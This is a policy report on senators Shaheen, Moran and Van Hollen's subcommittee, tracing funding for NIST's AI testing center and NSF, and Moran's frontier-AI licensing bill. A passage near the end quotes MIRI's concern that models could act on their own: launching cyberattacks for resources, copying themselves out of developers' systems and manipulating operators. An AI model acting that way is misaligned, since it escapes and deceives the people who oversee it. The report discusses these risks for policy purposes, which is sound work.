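# Jeanne Shaheen, Jerry Moran and Chris Van Hollen on AI: The Leaders of the Senate Subcommittee That Funds NIST, NSF and Export Controls

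## The subcommittee, its three leaders and their power over AI policy

US Senators Jeanne Shaheen (Democrat, New Hampshire), Jerry Moran (Republican, Kansas) and Chris Van Hollen (Democrat, Maryland) have led the Senate Appropriations Subcommittee on Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (the CJS subcommittee) since 2021. The subcommittee writes the Senate's version of the yearly law that funds the federal unit that tests AI models, much of the AI research at American universities, and the agency that decides which AI chips American companies may sell to China. Congress has passed little legislation on AI itself, so the yearly budget is one of the few tools it regularly uses to steer federal agencies' work on AI. These three senators have had more say than most of their colleagues over the part of the budget their subcommittee covers.

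AI is a small part of their job, and AI programs compete for money with prisons, weather satellites and Moon rockets. The fiscal 2026 law gave the CJS agencies $82.6 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2027 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)* (2026). Of that, the Justice Department, which includes the FBI and the federal prisons, received $37.1 billion. The science agencies, chiefly NASA and the National Science Foundation, received $33.2 billion, and the whole Commerce Department received $11.1 billion.

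### Who held which post

The majority party in the Senate supplies the chair of each subcommittee. The senior member from the other party is the ranking member.

| Congress | Senate majority | Chair | Ranking member |
|---|---|---|---|
| 117th (2021–2022) | Democratic | Shaheen | Moran |
| 118th (2023–2024) | Democratic | Shaheen | Moran |
| 119th (2025–2026) | Republican | Moran | Van Hollen |
| 120th (from January 2027) | Democratic | open | open |

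Shaheen and Moran had already led the subcommittee together before 2021, with Moran as chair. In 2025, Moran became chair again because Republicans had won the Senate, and Shaheen moved to the Agriculture subcommittee. Van Hollen, who had chaired the Financial Services subcommittee, took the Democratic seat she left, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Senate Appoints Key Subcommittee Leaders*. A Democratic party rule probably explains Shaheen's move. Under what the Eno Center calls the "share the wealth" rule, a senator who is the top Democrat on a major committee goes to the back of the line for Appropriations subcommittees. Roll Call (2024) describes a narrower version, in which the senator is barred only if a more junior member wants the post. Shaheen became the top Democrat on the Foreign Relations Committee in January 2025, so either version would have applied to her.

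Shaheen's Foreign Relations post gave her a different route into AI policy, through the dispute over chip sales to China. Van Hollen sits on the Banking Committee, which handles export control law, and Moran sits on the Commerce Committee, which handles most bills about NIST and many about AI. Those committees write authorizations, which are laws that create a program or set its powers but may provide no money. An appropriation provides the money, usually for one year. A senator who sits on both an authorizing committee and the Appropriations Committee can propose a program in the first and help fund it in the second.

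Home-state interests make their records on AI harder to interpret. NIST's main campus is in Gaithersburg, Maryland, so cuts to the agency threaten jobs held by Van Hollen's constituents. He would have reason to defend its budget even if it did no work on AI.

### The agencies

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. Its staff wrote the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary 2023 guide to finding and reducing the risks of AI systems. NIST does not regulate AI companies.

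The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the NIST unit that tests AI models, including frontier models (the most capable general-purpose systems of their time). The Biden administration founded it as the US AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in June 2025.

The National Science Foundation (NSF) pays for basic research and education in engineering and the sciences outside medicine. The Congressional Research Service calls it a primary source of federal support for university research in those fields, which include AI.

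The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), also part of the Commerce Department, licenses and polices sensitive exports. Its officials decide whether Nvidia may sell a given AI chip to a Chinese buyer, and its budget limits how many people can check where the chips end up.

### How Congress makes a spending bill

The process starts with the president's budget request, which is only a proposal. For fiscal 2026 (October 2025 to September 2026), the Trump administration requested $67.7 billion for the CJS agencies, 17.9% less than the year before, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2026 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)* (2025). The chair and ranking member usually respond first at hearings, where they can press the commerce secretary or the head of NSF to defend a cut and make a commitment on the record.

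Next, the full Appropriations Committee divides a total among its twelve subcommittees, and the CJS chair's staff draft a bill that fits the CJS share. Without a total, the work stalls, as it did with the fiscal 2027 bills. *Energy, enviro spending work teeters in the Senate*, in E&E News, reported that senior appropriators felt close to a deal but had no overall figure to work with. The chair has the most power at this stage, because it takes votes to remove a program from the draft or add one the chair left out. The ranking member doesn't control the text but negotiates over it, and usually wins substantial concessions because the bill will later need votes from the minority.

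The committee then holds a markup, a meeting where members amend the draft and vote on it. Either leader can offer amendments or try to broker a compromise. In July 2025, the markup of the fiscal 2026 CJS bill broke down over the site of a new FBI headquarters, and Moran, Van Hollen and Lisa Murkowski, a Republican from Alaska, tried to resolve the dispute, according to Raw Story's *'Plunged into chaos'*. The dispute was unrelated to AI, but it delayed the whole bill, including the money for CAISI and NSF. On July 17 the committee approved a bill worth $82.95 billion, 22.5% more than the administration had requested.

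After the markup, a bill goes to the Senate floor, where ending debate normally takes 60 of 100 votes. Republicans held 53 seats in the 119th Congress, so although Moran could draft a bill without Democrats, he could not expect to pass it without their votes. The ranking member's bargaining power comes from that need for Democratic votes.

The House writes its own bill, and the two chambers have to agree on a single text. The leaders of the two CJS subcommittees settle what they can and hand the rest to the leaders of the full committees. For fiscal 2026, a House bill funded the CJS agencies along with two other groups of agencies. The House took it up on January 8, 2026, and President Trump signed it on January 23, almost four months into the fiscal year. Its CJS total of $82.62 billion was $14.9 billion above the president's request and within half a percent of the Senate committee's figure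 from the previous July. At least for that year's total, the committee's bill was a much better guide than the request to what the CJS agencies would get.

The leaders still have influence after the president signs a spending bill. In the fiscal 2026 law, Congress required NIST to send the two Appropriations Committees a spending plan for certain construction money, and let the agency spend that money only under the procedure for reprogramming. An agency reprograms funds when it shifts them from one purpose to another within its budget, and it has to notify the committees in advance.

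### What a continuing resolution takes away

A continuing resolution is a stopgap law that keeps agencies running, usually near the previous year's funding level, when the annual bills are late. It replaces most of the steps above with a formula, so the chair has no subcommittee draft to shape and the ranking member has no markup at which to offer an amendment. The conditions in the old law generally carry over, so a program that Congress has created or expanded since then has no funding line of its own.

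The clearest case is fiscal 2025, when Trump signed a continuing resolution for the whole year on March 15, 2025. It held most CJS accounts at the fiscal 2024 level but removed the money for earmarks, the local projects that individual members request. That alone cut the funding of NIST's research account by about a fifth. The president also gained some discretion, because Congress had labeled $2 billion of the CJS money as emergency funding, which became available only if he agreed with the label. The White House budget office agreed to $1.44 billion of it, the Congressional Research Service reports.

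A president who wants less direction from Congress therefore has reason to like stopgaps. *Republicans fight each other over spending strategy* (Everett, 2025) described a split in August 2025 between the White House and congressional conservatives, who preferred another year-long freeze, and the many Senate Republicans who wanted bipartisan bills. Those senators got their CJS bill, but only after a 43-day government shutdown. Members of the House and Senate spending committees have since told NOTUS that they fear for their authority (*Congressional Appropriators Worry Their Committees' Powers Are Waning*).

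### Floors, ceilings and the explanatory statement

In a spending law, a line's value to a program depends on a few words around the number. The fiscal 2026 law, printed in the Congressional Record under *Commerce, Justice, Science; Energy and Water Development; and Interior and Environment Appropriations* (2026), has examples of each kind of wording.

"Not less than" sets a minimum. Congress gave the International Trade Administration, another Commerce Department agency, $582 million and required that "not less than $16,400,000" of it go to enforcing certain trade duties against China. "Up to" and "not to exceed" set a maximum. NIST may use "up to one percent" of the money for certain construction projects on administering them, but it doesn't have to use any. Press releases about spending bills tend to report minimums and maximums in the same way, even though a maximum doesn't guarantee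 a program any money. Congress can also set an exact amount, as it did with the $175 million that "shall be for" NIST's program to help small manufacturers.

Many of the instructions that matter for AI are in the explanatory statement rather than the law itself. Congress publishes this document with a spending bill to tell agencies how to divide the money. The law's paragraph on NIST's research account does not mention AI or CAISI, so direction on the center has to come through the statement. The subcommittee leaders and their staff negotiate much of that text.

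In section 4 of the fiscal 2026 law, Congress declared that the explanatory statement, which the chair of the House Appropriations Committee had submitted that January, "shall have the same effect" on the allocation of funds "as if it were a joint explanatory statement of a committee of conference." A committee of conference is the formal body in which the House and Senate reconcile two versions of a bill, and its joint statement customarily records what both chambers meant. The two chambers now often skip the conference and negotiate privately, so section 4 gives the privately negotiated statement the same standing as one from a conference.

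The Supreme Court held in *Lincoln v. Vigil* (1993) that when Congress gives an agency a lump sum, directions in committee reports and similar documents do not legally bind the agency. Agencies mostly comply anyway, because the people who wrote the directions will also write next year's budget. This incentive is weaker under an administration that is proposing to cut the agency regardless.

Congress can make part of the explanatory statement binding by referring to it in the law. It did this for NIST's earmarks. The law requires that $405 million, nearly a third of the research account, go to the projects "and in the amounts" listed in a table in the statement. The law does not refer to the statement's advice on how NIST should test AI models, so that advice is not binding. When a senator announces money for AI, it is worth checking whether the figure is a minimum or a maximum, and whether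 it appears in the law or only in the statement.

### The posts in January 2027

Shaheen did not run for reelection in 2026 and is leaving the Senate. Representative Chris Pappas, also a Democrat, won her seat on November 3, the night Democrats retook the chamber, according to PBS News' *Democrats take control of the Senate after winning key midterm races* (2026). The party will have 56 seats, according to the Senate Democratic Caucus' *Leader Schumer Announces Historic Senate Democratic Leadership Team For The 120th Congress* (2026). Moran will therefore lose the subcommittee chair in January, and Van Hollen, its ranking member, is the natural successor.

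Nothing official confirms that yet. The caucus's December 3 list covers party leadership posts but not committee chairs, and Van Hollen is not on it. He lost the majority leader race to Chuck Schumer on December 1, which MPR News' *Schumer is reelected Democratic leader, defeating an insurgent challenge from Van Hollen* (2026) describes as a rare family fight. Van Hollen received 12 votes, according to *The Senators Who Voted for Van Hollen Over Schumer* (Lee, 2026). The defeat does not necessarily mean he will lose the subcommittee, since Democrats assign those posts largely by seniority. He is more likely to lose it in a reshuffle. Shaheen's exit opens the top Democratic seat on Foreign Relations, and if someone who leads an Appropriations subcommittee takes it, the "share the wealth" rule could start another round of moves.

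Moran may not stay on as the subcommittee's top Republican either. Susan Collins of Maine, who chairs the full Appropriations Committee, lost her race, and within a week Murkowski was seeking to succeed her as its leading Republican, as Rowe (2026) reported in *Murkowski vying for ranking member on Senate Appropriations Committee*. Moran is challenging Murkowski even though she has seniority. Some Republicans worry that she would strike spending deals with Democrats that the rest of the party would not support, according to Raw Story's *Thune's leadership rattled as GOP brawl threatens to blow up Senate seniority* (2026). The contest was still open on December 4, when Ruskin (2026) covered it in *Murkowski must fend off a rival to be top Republican*. If Moran wins, he could keep the CJS post too, because Republicans have no equivalent of the Democratic rule. But the party's leader on the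 full committee has often taken the Defense subcommittee, as Roll Call noted, and Moran might too.

The answers may take some weeks. In early 2023, the committee's leaders were still finishing their list of subcommittee posts when the Senate formally organized, as Quigley and Krawzak reported in *Major shakeup expected on Senate Appropriations subcommittees*. Whoever chairs the CJS subcommittee in 2027 will be four votes short of 60 and will need the signature of a president who has promised to veto the Democrats' agenda. The new leaders may also inherit unfinished work, because the fiscal 2027 CJS bill will lapse if it has not become law when the old Congress ends on January 3. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released the bill and its explanatory statement on November 12, while Moran was still chair.

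## Funding for NIST's AI center and for NSF, fiscal 2024 to 2027

Moran's November draft is the fourth yearly CJS bill since the Commerce Department announced the AI Safety Institute, now CAISI, in November 2023. Over those years Congress has never set aside more than $10 million a year for it, and that amount was a maximum. NSF gets almost 900 times as much. On AI funding, the senators have therefore mostly protected large science budgets, which include one very small AI testing program.

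### Fiscal 2024: the first $10 million

The institute started without any money of its own. Fiscal 2024 was already under way when the department announced it, and Congress had not finished that year's spending bills. On January 5, 2024, four senators wrote to Shaheen and Moran to ask for $10 million: Republicans Todd Young of Indiana and Mike Rounds of South Dakota, and Democrats Martin Heinrich of New Mexico and Maria Cantwell of Washington. In the letter, which the Office of Senator Todd Young (2024) published, they called the institute "pivotal and cost-effective" and said NIST would use the money to hire experts in measuring what AI models can do and in red teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. The money would also help set up a joint research center on testing methods and support a consortium through which companies and other outside groups would contribute.

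Shaheen and Moran put the money in the bill. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Colleagues Lead Effort to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*, the four senators said they were pleased and described it as $10 million in initial funding, though Congress had approved "up to" $10 million. Congress also cut NIST's total budget that year by more than 10 percent, to $1.46 billion, while NIST had to build the new program.

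Shaheen's fiscal 2025 bill, her last as chair, would have given NIST more money. The Appropriations Committee approved it 26 to 3, but Congress never passed it. The full-year continuing resolution of March 2025 instead gave NIST's laboratories $857.2 million, the same as the year before. The bill is decent evidence of what Shaheen wanted for the agency, and judging by the vote, few Republicans on the committee objected.

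### The July 2025 markups

For fiscal 2026, the Trump administration asked Congress to cut NSF's funding by 55.8 percent and to give NIST $832 million, 28 percent less than the year before. (The committee's Democrats put the NSF cut at 57 percent, probably because they measured from a slightly higher starting point.) Moran's bill left out most of these cuts. It included $1.605 billion for NIST, according to a Senate Appropriations Committee summary, and $9 billion for NSF, according to senators.

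The bill then nearly failed over the location of the FBI's headquarters. The administration had decided to move the headquarters into the Ronald Reagan Building in Washington instead of the site the government had already approved in Greenbelt, Maryland. At the markup on July 10, Van Hollen, a Maryland senator, offered an amendment to bar federal money for a move anywhere but Greenbelt, and the committee adopted it. Support for the bill had stood at 21 to 6, as Axios (2025) reported, but senators began switching their votes. The committee went into an indefinite recess, according to the Space Foundation's *Full Committee Markup of Military Construction, Veterans Affairs and Commerce, Justice, Science* (2025).

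A week later, on July 17, the committee removed the amendment by 15 votes to 14 and approved the bill 19 to 10. The margin was much narrower than Shaheen's 26 to 3, but it is weak evidence of lower support for science, because the dispute was about the FBI. The Senate passed the final bill 82 to 15 in January.

In a vote at the markups that is more informative about NSF, the committee rejected, 14 to 15, an amendment on research grants that the agency had canceled. Congress decides how much NSF can spend, but the agency picks the grants, and under this administration it had been canceling some it had already awarded. A majority of the committee would protect NSF's total funding, but by one vote the committee declined to intervene in the dispute over individual grants.

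### The fiscal 2026 law

After the 43-day shutdown, Congress had until January 30, 2026 to finish the bill or risk another shutdown, according to *Analysis of the Final FY 2026 CJS Appropriations Bills* (2026) by COSSA, an association that lobbies for social science research. The House passed the bill 397 to 28, and the Senate passed it on January 15.

In the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Congress Approves FY 2026 Commerce, Justice, and Science Appropriations Bill* (2026), Moran praised the money for police, weather coverage and NASA's Moon program, along with steps toward "targeted reductions in spending," though the bill did not cut very much. He mentioned scientific research once and did not mention AI. The committee Democrats' summary, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Fiscal Year 2026 Appropriations Bill*, calls the proposed NSF cut "ludicrous." The word is not a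 quotation from Van Hollen, though he was the Democrats' lead negotiator on the bill.

NSF received $8.75 billion, $250 million less than the figure senators had given in July but more than double the request. This included $7.18 billion for research, the same as in fiscal 2025, and $938 million for education and training. Both sums cover more than AI, which the summaries mention only as one of several priorities. But NSF was the largest federal funder of university research in computer and information sciences in fiscal 2024, according to *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), a House Science Committee briefing paper for a hearing. The requested cut of more than half would therefore very likely have reduced funding for academic AI research.

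NIST's total rose to $1.847 billion, but most of the increase was not for NIST's own work. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026), a set of slides from NIST's budget and policy offices, separates funding for the agency's programs from earmarks. The table below combines those figures with the ones Gates and Szakal presented in June 2026 for the following year.

| NIST funding, $ millions | 2024 law | 2025 law | 2026 law | 2027 request | 2027 House bill |
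|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory programs | 857.2 | 857.2 | 843.9 | 729.2 | 725.4 |
| Manufacturing programs | 212.0 | 212.0 | 212.0 | 37.0 | 212.0 |
| Upkeep of NIST's buildings | 87.8 | 87.8 | 128.0 | 87.8 | 87.8 |
| Earmarks | 303.0 | 0 | 663.2 | 0 | 274.6 |
| Total | 1,460.0 | 1,157.0 | 1,847.1 | 854.0 | 1,299.8 |

NIST's total funding grew by $690 million between fiscal 2025 and 2026, with $663 million of the increase going to earmarks. Funding for the laboratories, which includes the AI work, fell by $13 million. Apart from earmarks, the only part of NIST's budget that grew was building upkeep, including work on the utility plant at the Gaithersburg campus in Van Hollen's state.

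*Science Survives Existential Threat From Trump Budget*, a Senate Commerce Committee press release, credits the law with $169 million more for NIST research than in fiscal 2024. That figure counts earmarks as research because Congress pays for many of them through NIST's research account. It would be fairer to say that the senators saved the laboratories from a cut of about $150 million but did not give them enough to keep up with inflation.

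### CAISI's share

The fiscal 2026 explanatory statement, as quoted by Federal Budget IQ, provides "no less than $55,000,000" for AI research and measurement science at NIST and "up to $10,000,000" to expand NIST's AI efforts through CAISI.

CAISI's $10 million ceiling is 0.54 percent of NIST's $1.847 billion budget. That percentage understates CAISI's size within the agency because much of the total is earmarks. Without them, NIST's budget is $1.184 billion and CAISI's share is about 0.8 percent. Earmarks in the research account alone came to $405 million, 40 times CAISI's ceiling. The ceiling is the same as in fiscal 2024, although by 2026 CAISI had many more models to test and they were far more capable.

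The two lines seem to describe what NIST was going to do anyway. Gates and Szakal put CAISI's fiscal 2026 budget at $11.0 million, slightly above the ceiling, and the House Science Committee counts $56.0 million for all of NIST's AI activities, slightly above the minimum. CAISI accounts for about a fifth of that money, and the rest pays for other research, measurement and standards work.

Advocates of more AI testing welcomed the law but saw it as a start. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), said the investment "plants a seed that will grow a forest." The year before, ARI had organized a letter in which two dozen organizations, academic institutions and AI companies asked for a larger NIST budget. In April 2026 a group of House members asked for "full resourcing" of NIST's AI work in fiscal 2027, in a letter posted by ARI (2026). They addressed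 it to the leaders of the House Appropriations Committee and its CJS subcommittee, so it put no direct pressure on Moran or Van Hollen.

### Fiscal 2027: the White House asks for a bigger CAISI

The Trump administration's fiscal 2027 request would cut NIST to $854 million but more than double CAISI's budget, from $11.0 million to $27 million according to the House Science Committee, or $28 million according to NIST's slides. The difference between the two figures seems to be an accounting adjustment of just under $1 million. The request adds $17.0 million for AI at NIST, of which $16.1 million is to expand CAISI.

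About $11 million of the expansion would pay to evaluate American and foreign AI systems, including their weaknesses and the threats they pose to national security. Another $5 million would go to researching and publishing evaluations of frontier models and promoting AI that "protects free speech and American values." The request includes 34 new positions for AI work. NIST's other fields would lose money. The request would cut quantum research by $28 million and biotechnology by $19 million, and end the $175 million program for small manufacturers.

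The administration has now asked for more money for CAISI than Congress has ever allowed, which makes it harder to describe the senators as defending federal AI work against the president. They did defend NIST and NSF, and CAISI depends on NIST's laboratories and on researchers whose training NSF often pays for.

The House took a middle course on the totals. Its Appropriations Committee reported its bill on May 15, 2026, with $7 billion for NSF and $1.3 billion for NIST, according to the House Appropriations Committee's *Fiscal Year 2027 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill*. The NIST figure exceeds the request only because it keeps the manufacturing program and adds $275 million in earmarks. The bill provides $725 million for NIST's laboratories. That is $119 million less than in fiscal 2026 and $4 million less than the White House requested, according to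 the House Appropriations Committee Democrats' *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies*.

A commerce secretary created CAISI, and a later secretary could close it. On June 25 the House Science Committee advanced a bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that would write the center into law and authorize funding for it, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). If the bill passed, CAISI would be harder to abolish, but it would still depend on the annual CJS bill for money.

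### Moran's draft

Moran's draft appeared on November 12. The figures given here for the draft come from the Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' summary, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*. The figure for the NSF request comes from COSSA's *FY 2027 House CJS Appropriations Analysis* (2026).

| | NSF | NIST, total | NIST, without earmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2026 law | $8.75 billion | $1.85 billion | $1.18 billion |
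| White House request | $3.96 billion | $0.85 billion | $0.85 billion |
| House bill | $7.0 billion | $1.3 billion | $1.03 billion |
| Moran's draft | $8.8 billion | $1.1 billion | not stated |

Moran's draft would keep NSF's funding about level for another year, at more than twice the president's request and $1.8 billion above the House figure. This is the second year in a row that he has rejected a cut of more than half proposed by a president of his own party.

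The change in NIST's funding is harder to assess. The draft seems to cut the agency's funding by about $750 million, leaving it with less than the House would. But $663 million of NIST's fiscal 2026 money was earmarks, which expire after a year unless Congress approves new ones. Of those, $405 million went through the research account and $258 million paid for construction projects outside NIST. The summary does not show whether the $1.1 billion includes any new earmarks, so the size of the cut to the rest of NIST's budget is unclear.

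If the $1.1 billion includes no earmarks, it should be compared with $1.18 billion, which makes the cut roughly $80 million, allowing for rounding. Building upkeep would account for about half of that cut if Moran returned it to its usual $88 million, as both the White House and the House propose, and the laboratories might then lose very little. But if the $1.1 billion does include earmarks, they come out of the money for NIST's own programs, and the laboratories could face a serious cut. The committee's figure for fiscal 2026 did include earmarks, which is some reason to expect the worse case. The summary has no separate figure for CAISI.

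Moran's committee, Senate Appropriations, defends its choices in general terms in its *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027*. It lists AI among the research fields it supports at NIST and NSF, and says it had to balance science against law enforcement, national security and space exploration "while having limited resources." This is the closest thing to a reply to those who think NIST's AI work is underfunded.

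The subcommittee's spending limit only partly explains why CAISI's funding is small. Any increase for CAISI has to come from elsewhere in the bill, but raising it to the level the White House wants would cost only $17 million, or about 0.02 percent of the total. By the committee's count, Moran's draft totals $81.1 billion, about $3 billion more than in fiscal 2026. He put much of the increase into other agencies. The FBI would get around $900 million more, NASA about $500 million more, and the Census Bureau some $450 million more to prepare for the 2030 census, which the Constitution requires. Priorities and habit probably matter too, as does the lack of any senator with a strong reason to fight for CAISI's funding.

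### Where the bill stands

The draft is still some way from becoming law. The text the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) posted has no bill number and is marked for use "in preparation for markup." A date line left over from June suggests that the committee had hoped to act much earlier. The committee released its last five bills for the year on November 16, so the Senate now has a starting position for negotiations on every spending bill.

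Van Hollen has not publicly endorsed the draft. The committee's majority released it without a statement from him or any other senator, and Moran is its only named sponsor. It is safer to treat the numbers as Moran's position than as a deal between the two. Van Hollen may see an advantage in waiting, since Democrats will control the Senate in January and could write the next version.

The stopgap that now funds the CJS agencies expires on December 11, and negotiations were continuing as of November, according to the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*. If the two parties can't agree by then, Congress will have to pass another stopgap or let the agencies shut down. A stopgap at last year's level would give NSF almost the same amount as Moran's bill. CAISI would most likely stay at about $11 million, and the increase the White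 House requested would have to wait unless Congress wrote an exception for it.

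## Bills on AI risk: Moran's proposals and the other two senators' positions

NIST and CAISI depend on AI companies' cooperation, and neither can stop a company from releasing a model. Moran has backed two bills that would have given the government more authority. One would have required federal agencies to follow NIST's advice on AI risk, and the other would have let the Commerce Department block the release of a dangerous model. Both expired when the 118th Congress ended in January 2025. Shaheen and Van Hollen seem to have sponsored nothing comparable on frontier models, although Van Hollen has been active on state AI laws and data centers.

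### Making agencies follow NIST's framework

In 2023 Moran tried to add a requirement of this kind to the annual defense policy bill, but the Senate did not adopt the amendment, according to Nextgov's *New bill aims to codify NIST AI risk management in federal procurement*. On November 2 Moran and Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced a similar measure as a standalone bill, the *Federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Act of 2023* (S. 3205).

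Moran made a modest case for the bill. In a press release, *Sens. Moran, Warner Introduce Legislation to Establish AI Guidelines for Federal Government* (2023), the senator said that private companies were already using NIST's "sensible guidelines" and that federal agencies should use them too. Moran cited threats to data privacy and the difficulty of verifying AI-generated data, but did not mention catastrophic risks.

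The bill would have given NIST a year to write guidance on how agencies should apply the AI Risk Management Framework. The White House budget office would then have had 180 days to order agencies to follow it, and the council that writes the government's purchasing rules would have had another year after that to issue regulations. If each body had used all its time, the purchasing rules would have arrived about two and a half years after the bill became law.

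Those rules would have mattered most to companies. Before an agency could buy an AI system, the supplier would have had to attest that it met NIST's standards. Standard contract language would also have required suppliers to give the government "appropriate access to data, models, and parameters" for testing. Parameters are the learned numbers that make up a model, and most leading AI companies keep them secret. The bill let NIST's director define appropriate access, so the director would have largely determined how much access suppliers had to give.

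The bill exempted national security systems, which include those used for intelligence work and for commanding military forces, from its rules on how agencies use AI. The exemption's wording did not cover the separate subsection on purchasing regulations, though the purchasing council might well have read it as doing so.

R Street's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Act of 2023/2024* (2024) is the most detailed outside review of the bill. R Street, a free-market think tank, was broadly favorable but thought the blanket exemption could harm security because it would excuse some of the government's most sensitive systems. It recommended internal audits for those systems instead. It also warned that small vendors might not be able to afford to comply, and noted that the bill specified no enforcement mechanism. It argued for a law partly because a later president could cancel President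 Biden's executive order on AI, signed three days before Moran introduced the bill. Trump canceled the order in January 2025.

Microsoft, Workday, Okta and the engineers' association IEEE-USA endorsed the bill, as did Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist. The companies' support is weaker evidence than Narayanan's that the bill was well designed. Workday, for example, described itself as an early adopter of the framework, so it would probably have spent less than its competitors to meet the requirement.

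S. 3205 would have required NIST to "monitor and review all" testing of the AI that agencies buy, a very large job, but it authorized no funds for the work, a weakness that R Street did not raise. The fiscal 2024 spending law, which Moran helped negotiate, then cut NIST's budget.

### From a framework to a licensing bill

Moran's second proposal covered only extreme risks, meaning AI's help with biological, chemical, nuclear or cyber attacks. In April 2024 Moran, Mitt Romney (Republican, Utah), Jack Reed (Democrat, Rhode Island) and Angus King (independent, Maine) sent the leaders of the Senate's AI working group a framework for overseeing frontier models. Moran said the four wanted "to begin the discussion," according to the Office of Senator Jack Reed's *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*. They left open whether a new agency or a coordinating body would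 oversee the models, and asked for public comments by May 17.

On December 19, 2024, the four senators and Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, introduced the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (S. 5616). It would have created an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department, led by a Senate-confirmed under secretary with national security experience. Agencies including NIST, BIS and the National Security Agency would each have lent the office at least one employee. The bill authorized $50 million for the office, five times the largest amount Congress has ever allowed for CAISI in a single year. Because the office would have been part of Commerce, the CJS subcommittee would have decided how much of that money the office received.

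A model had to meet three conditions to fall under the bill:

- Its developer used more than 10^26 operations (basic arithmetic steps) to train it.
- It was either a broadly capable general-purpose model or one designed for work on biology, chemistry, nuclear or radioactive materials, or cyber capabilities.
- It was "accessible to users in the United States."

The third condition is odd in a bill about models not yet on the market. Regulators would probably have applied the condition to any model a company planned to offer on that market.

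Data centers and chip sellers would have had lighter duties. The owner of a data center built to train such models, with a capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second, would have had to report its location and the owner's name. At full theoretical speed, a facility of that size could reach the bill's training threshold in about 12 days. Sellers of advanced chips and companies that rent out computing power would have had to collect each foreign customer's name and internet address, the place where the customer would use the product, and the identity of the real owners. They would also have had to report suspicious transactions.

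### One developer's path through the review

Suppose a company is training a general-purpose chatbot with 2 × 10^26 operations, and the office has issued all its standards. During training, the company has to follow the office's rules on red teaming and meet federal cybersecurity standards designed to prevent theft of the model. It reports to the office on both.

Before releasing a model, the company runs an evaluation that the office has designed. The test measures how much the model adds to a person's ability to create a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber threat, compared with what someone could do without any covered frontier model. The company therefore could not defend itself by showing that a rival's chatbot already gave the same help. It sends the results to the under secretary with written notice that it wants to release the model. The same steps apply if it plans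 to publish the model for anyone to download.

The under secretary can then choose whether to open a review. A review must end within 90 days of the office accepting the notice, and the company must hear the result within five days after that. If the under secretary finds that the company has not done enough to reduce the risks, the office can prohibit the release but must explain why. The company can fix the problem and ask for a second review, or appeal to the commerce secretary. Either takes up to another 90 days, so a company whose release was prohibited might wait about six months in all.

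Anyone who knowingly released a prohibited model could go to prison for up to 10 years. Breaking any other rule in the bill, including the reporting rules for data centers, could bring a fine of up to $1 million a day.

S. 5616 does not explicitly require the company to wait during the review. It bans only the release of a model that the under secretary has prohibited, and it lets the commerce secretary set timelines by regulation. A waiting period would probably have come from those regulations. The sponsors advertised a "presumption of approval" in *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, a release posted by Hassan's office. That phrase is not in the bill, but the effect would have been similar, since a model could go on sale unless the under secretary stopped it.

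### Support, criticism and what the bill left out

Two advocacy groups that favor AI regulation welcomed the bill. The Center for AI Policy said it would provide "a great deal of security at little or no cost to innovation," in *CAIP Applauds the Romney-Led, Bipartisan Bill to Address Catastrophic AI Risks* (2024). The group acknowledged that the bill had come too late to pass and hoped the next Congress would take it up. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation called it "a major step forward," as quoted in MacKenzie's *Senators Intro Bipartisan AI Bill to Mitigate Existential Risks*. MacKenzie also describes the bill as a safeguard against both misuse and misalignment, in which AI systems pursue goals their makers did not intend, but the text is almost entirely about misuse.

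The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit that sees a significant chance of advanced AI threatening humanity's existence, had raised this very gap months earlier. In *Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024), its comments on the April framework, MIRI praised the senators for taking extreme risks seriously. Its main request was that they also cover the danger of a model doing harm on its own, for example by launching a cyberattack to gain resources, copying itself out of the developer's systems or manipulating its operators. None of these requires a malicious user. The bill took up little of MIRI's advice:

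| MIRI's request, May 2024 | S. 5616, December 2024 |
|---|---|
| Test for models acting dangerously on their own | The office may require tests only for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks |
| Test during development as well as before release | Red-teaming rules apply during training, but only for the same five risks |
| Let the regulator update the computing threshold | The commerce secretary recommends changes to Congress at least every two years |
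| Require outside audits | Developers test their own models, and the office may review the results |

The threshold may have been the most practical problem. MIRI estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability halves about every eight months. At that rate, if a model took 10^26 operations when the senators introduced the bill, an equally capable one would take about an eighth as many two years later and would escape review. Congress would have had to pass a new law to lower the threshold.

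MIRI also pointed out that harm can occur while a company is still training a model or using it internally. The bill defined deployment as giving people outside the company access to a model, so a company could have used a new model internally indefinitely without running the evaluation. The office would have had to study "unforeseen challenges and new risks" every two years, which might have led Congress to widen the law later.

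Opponents of regulation had little time to attack S. 5616, which was pending for only two weeks, and few seem to have criticized it by name. An opinion piece in the Washington Examiner makes the general case against licensing AI. It compares AI to the early internet, arguing that strict safety rules would have been disastrous then because no regulator foresaw online shopping or the many small businesses that followed. It argues instead for NIST's voluntary guidelines and CAISI's voluntary agreements with developers.

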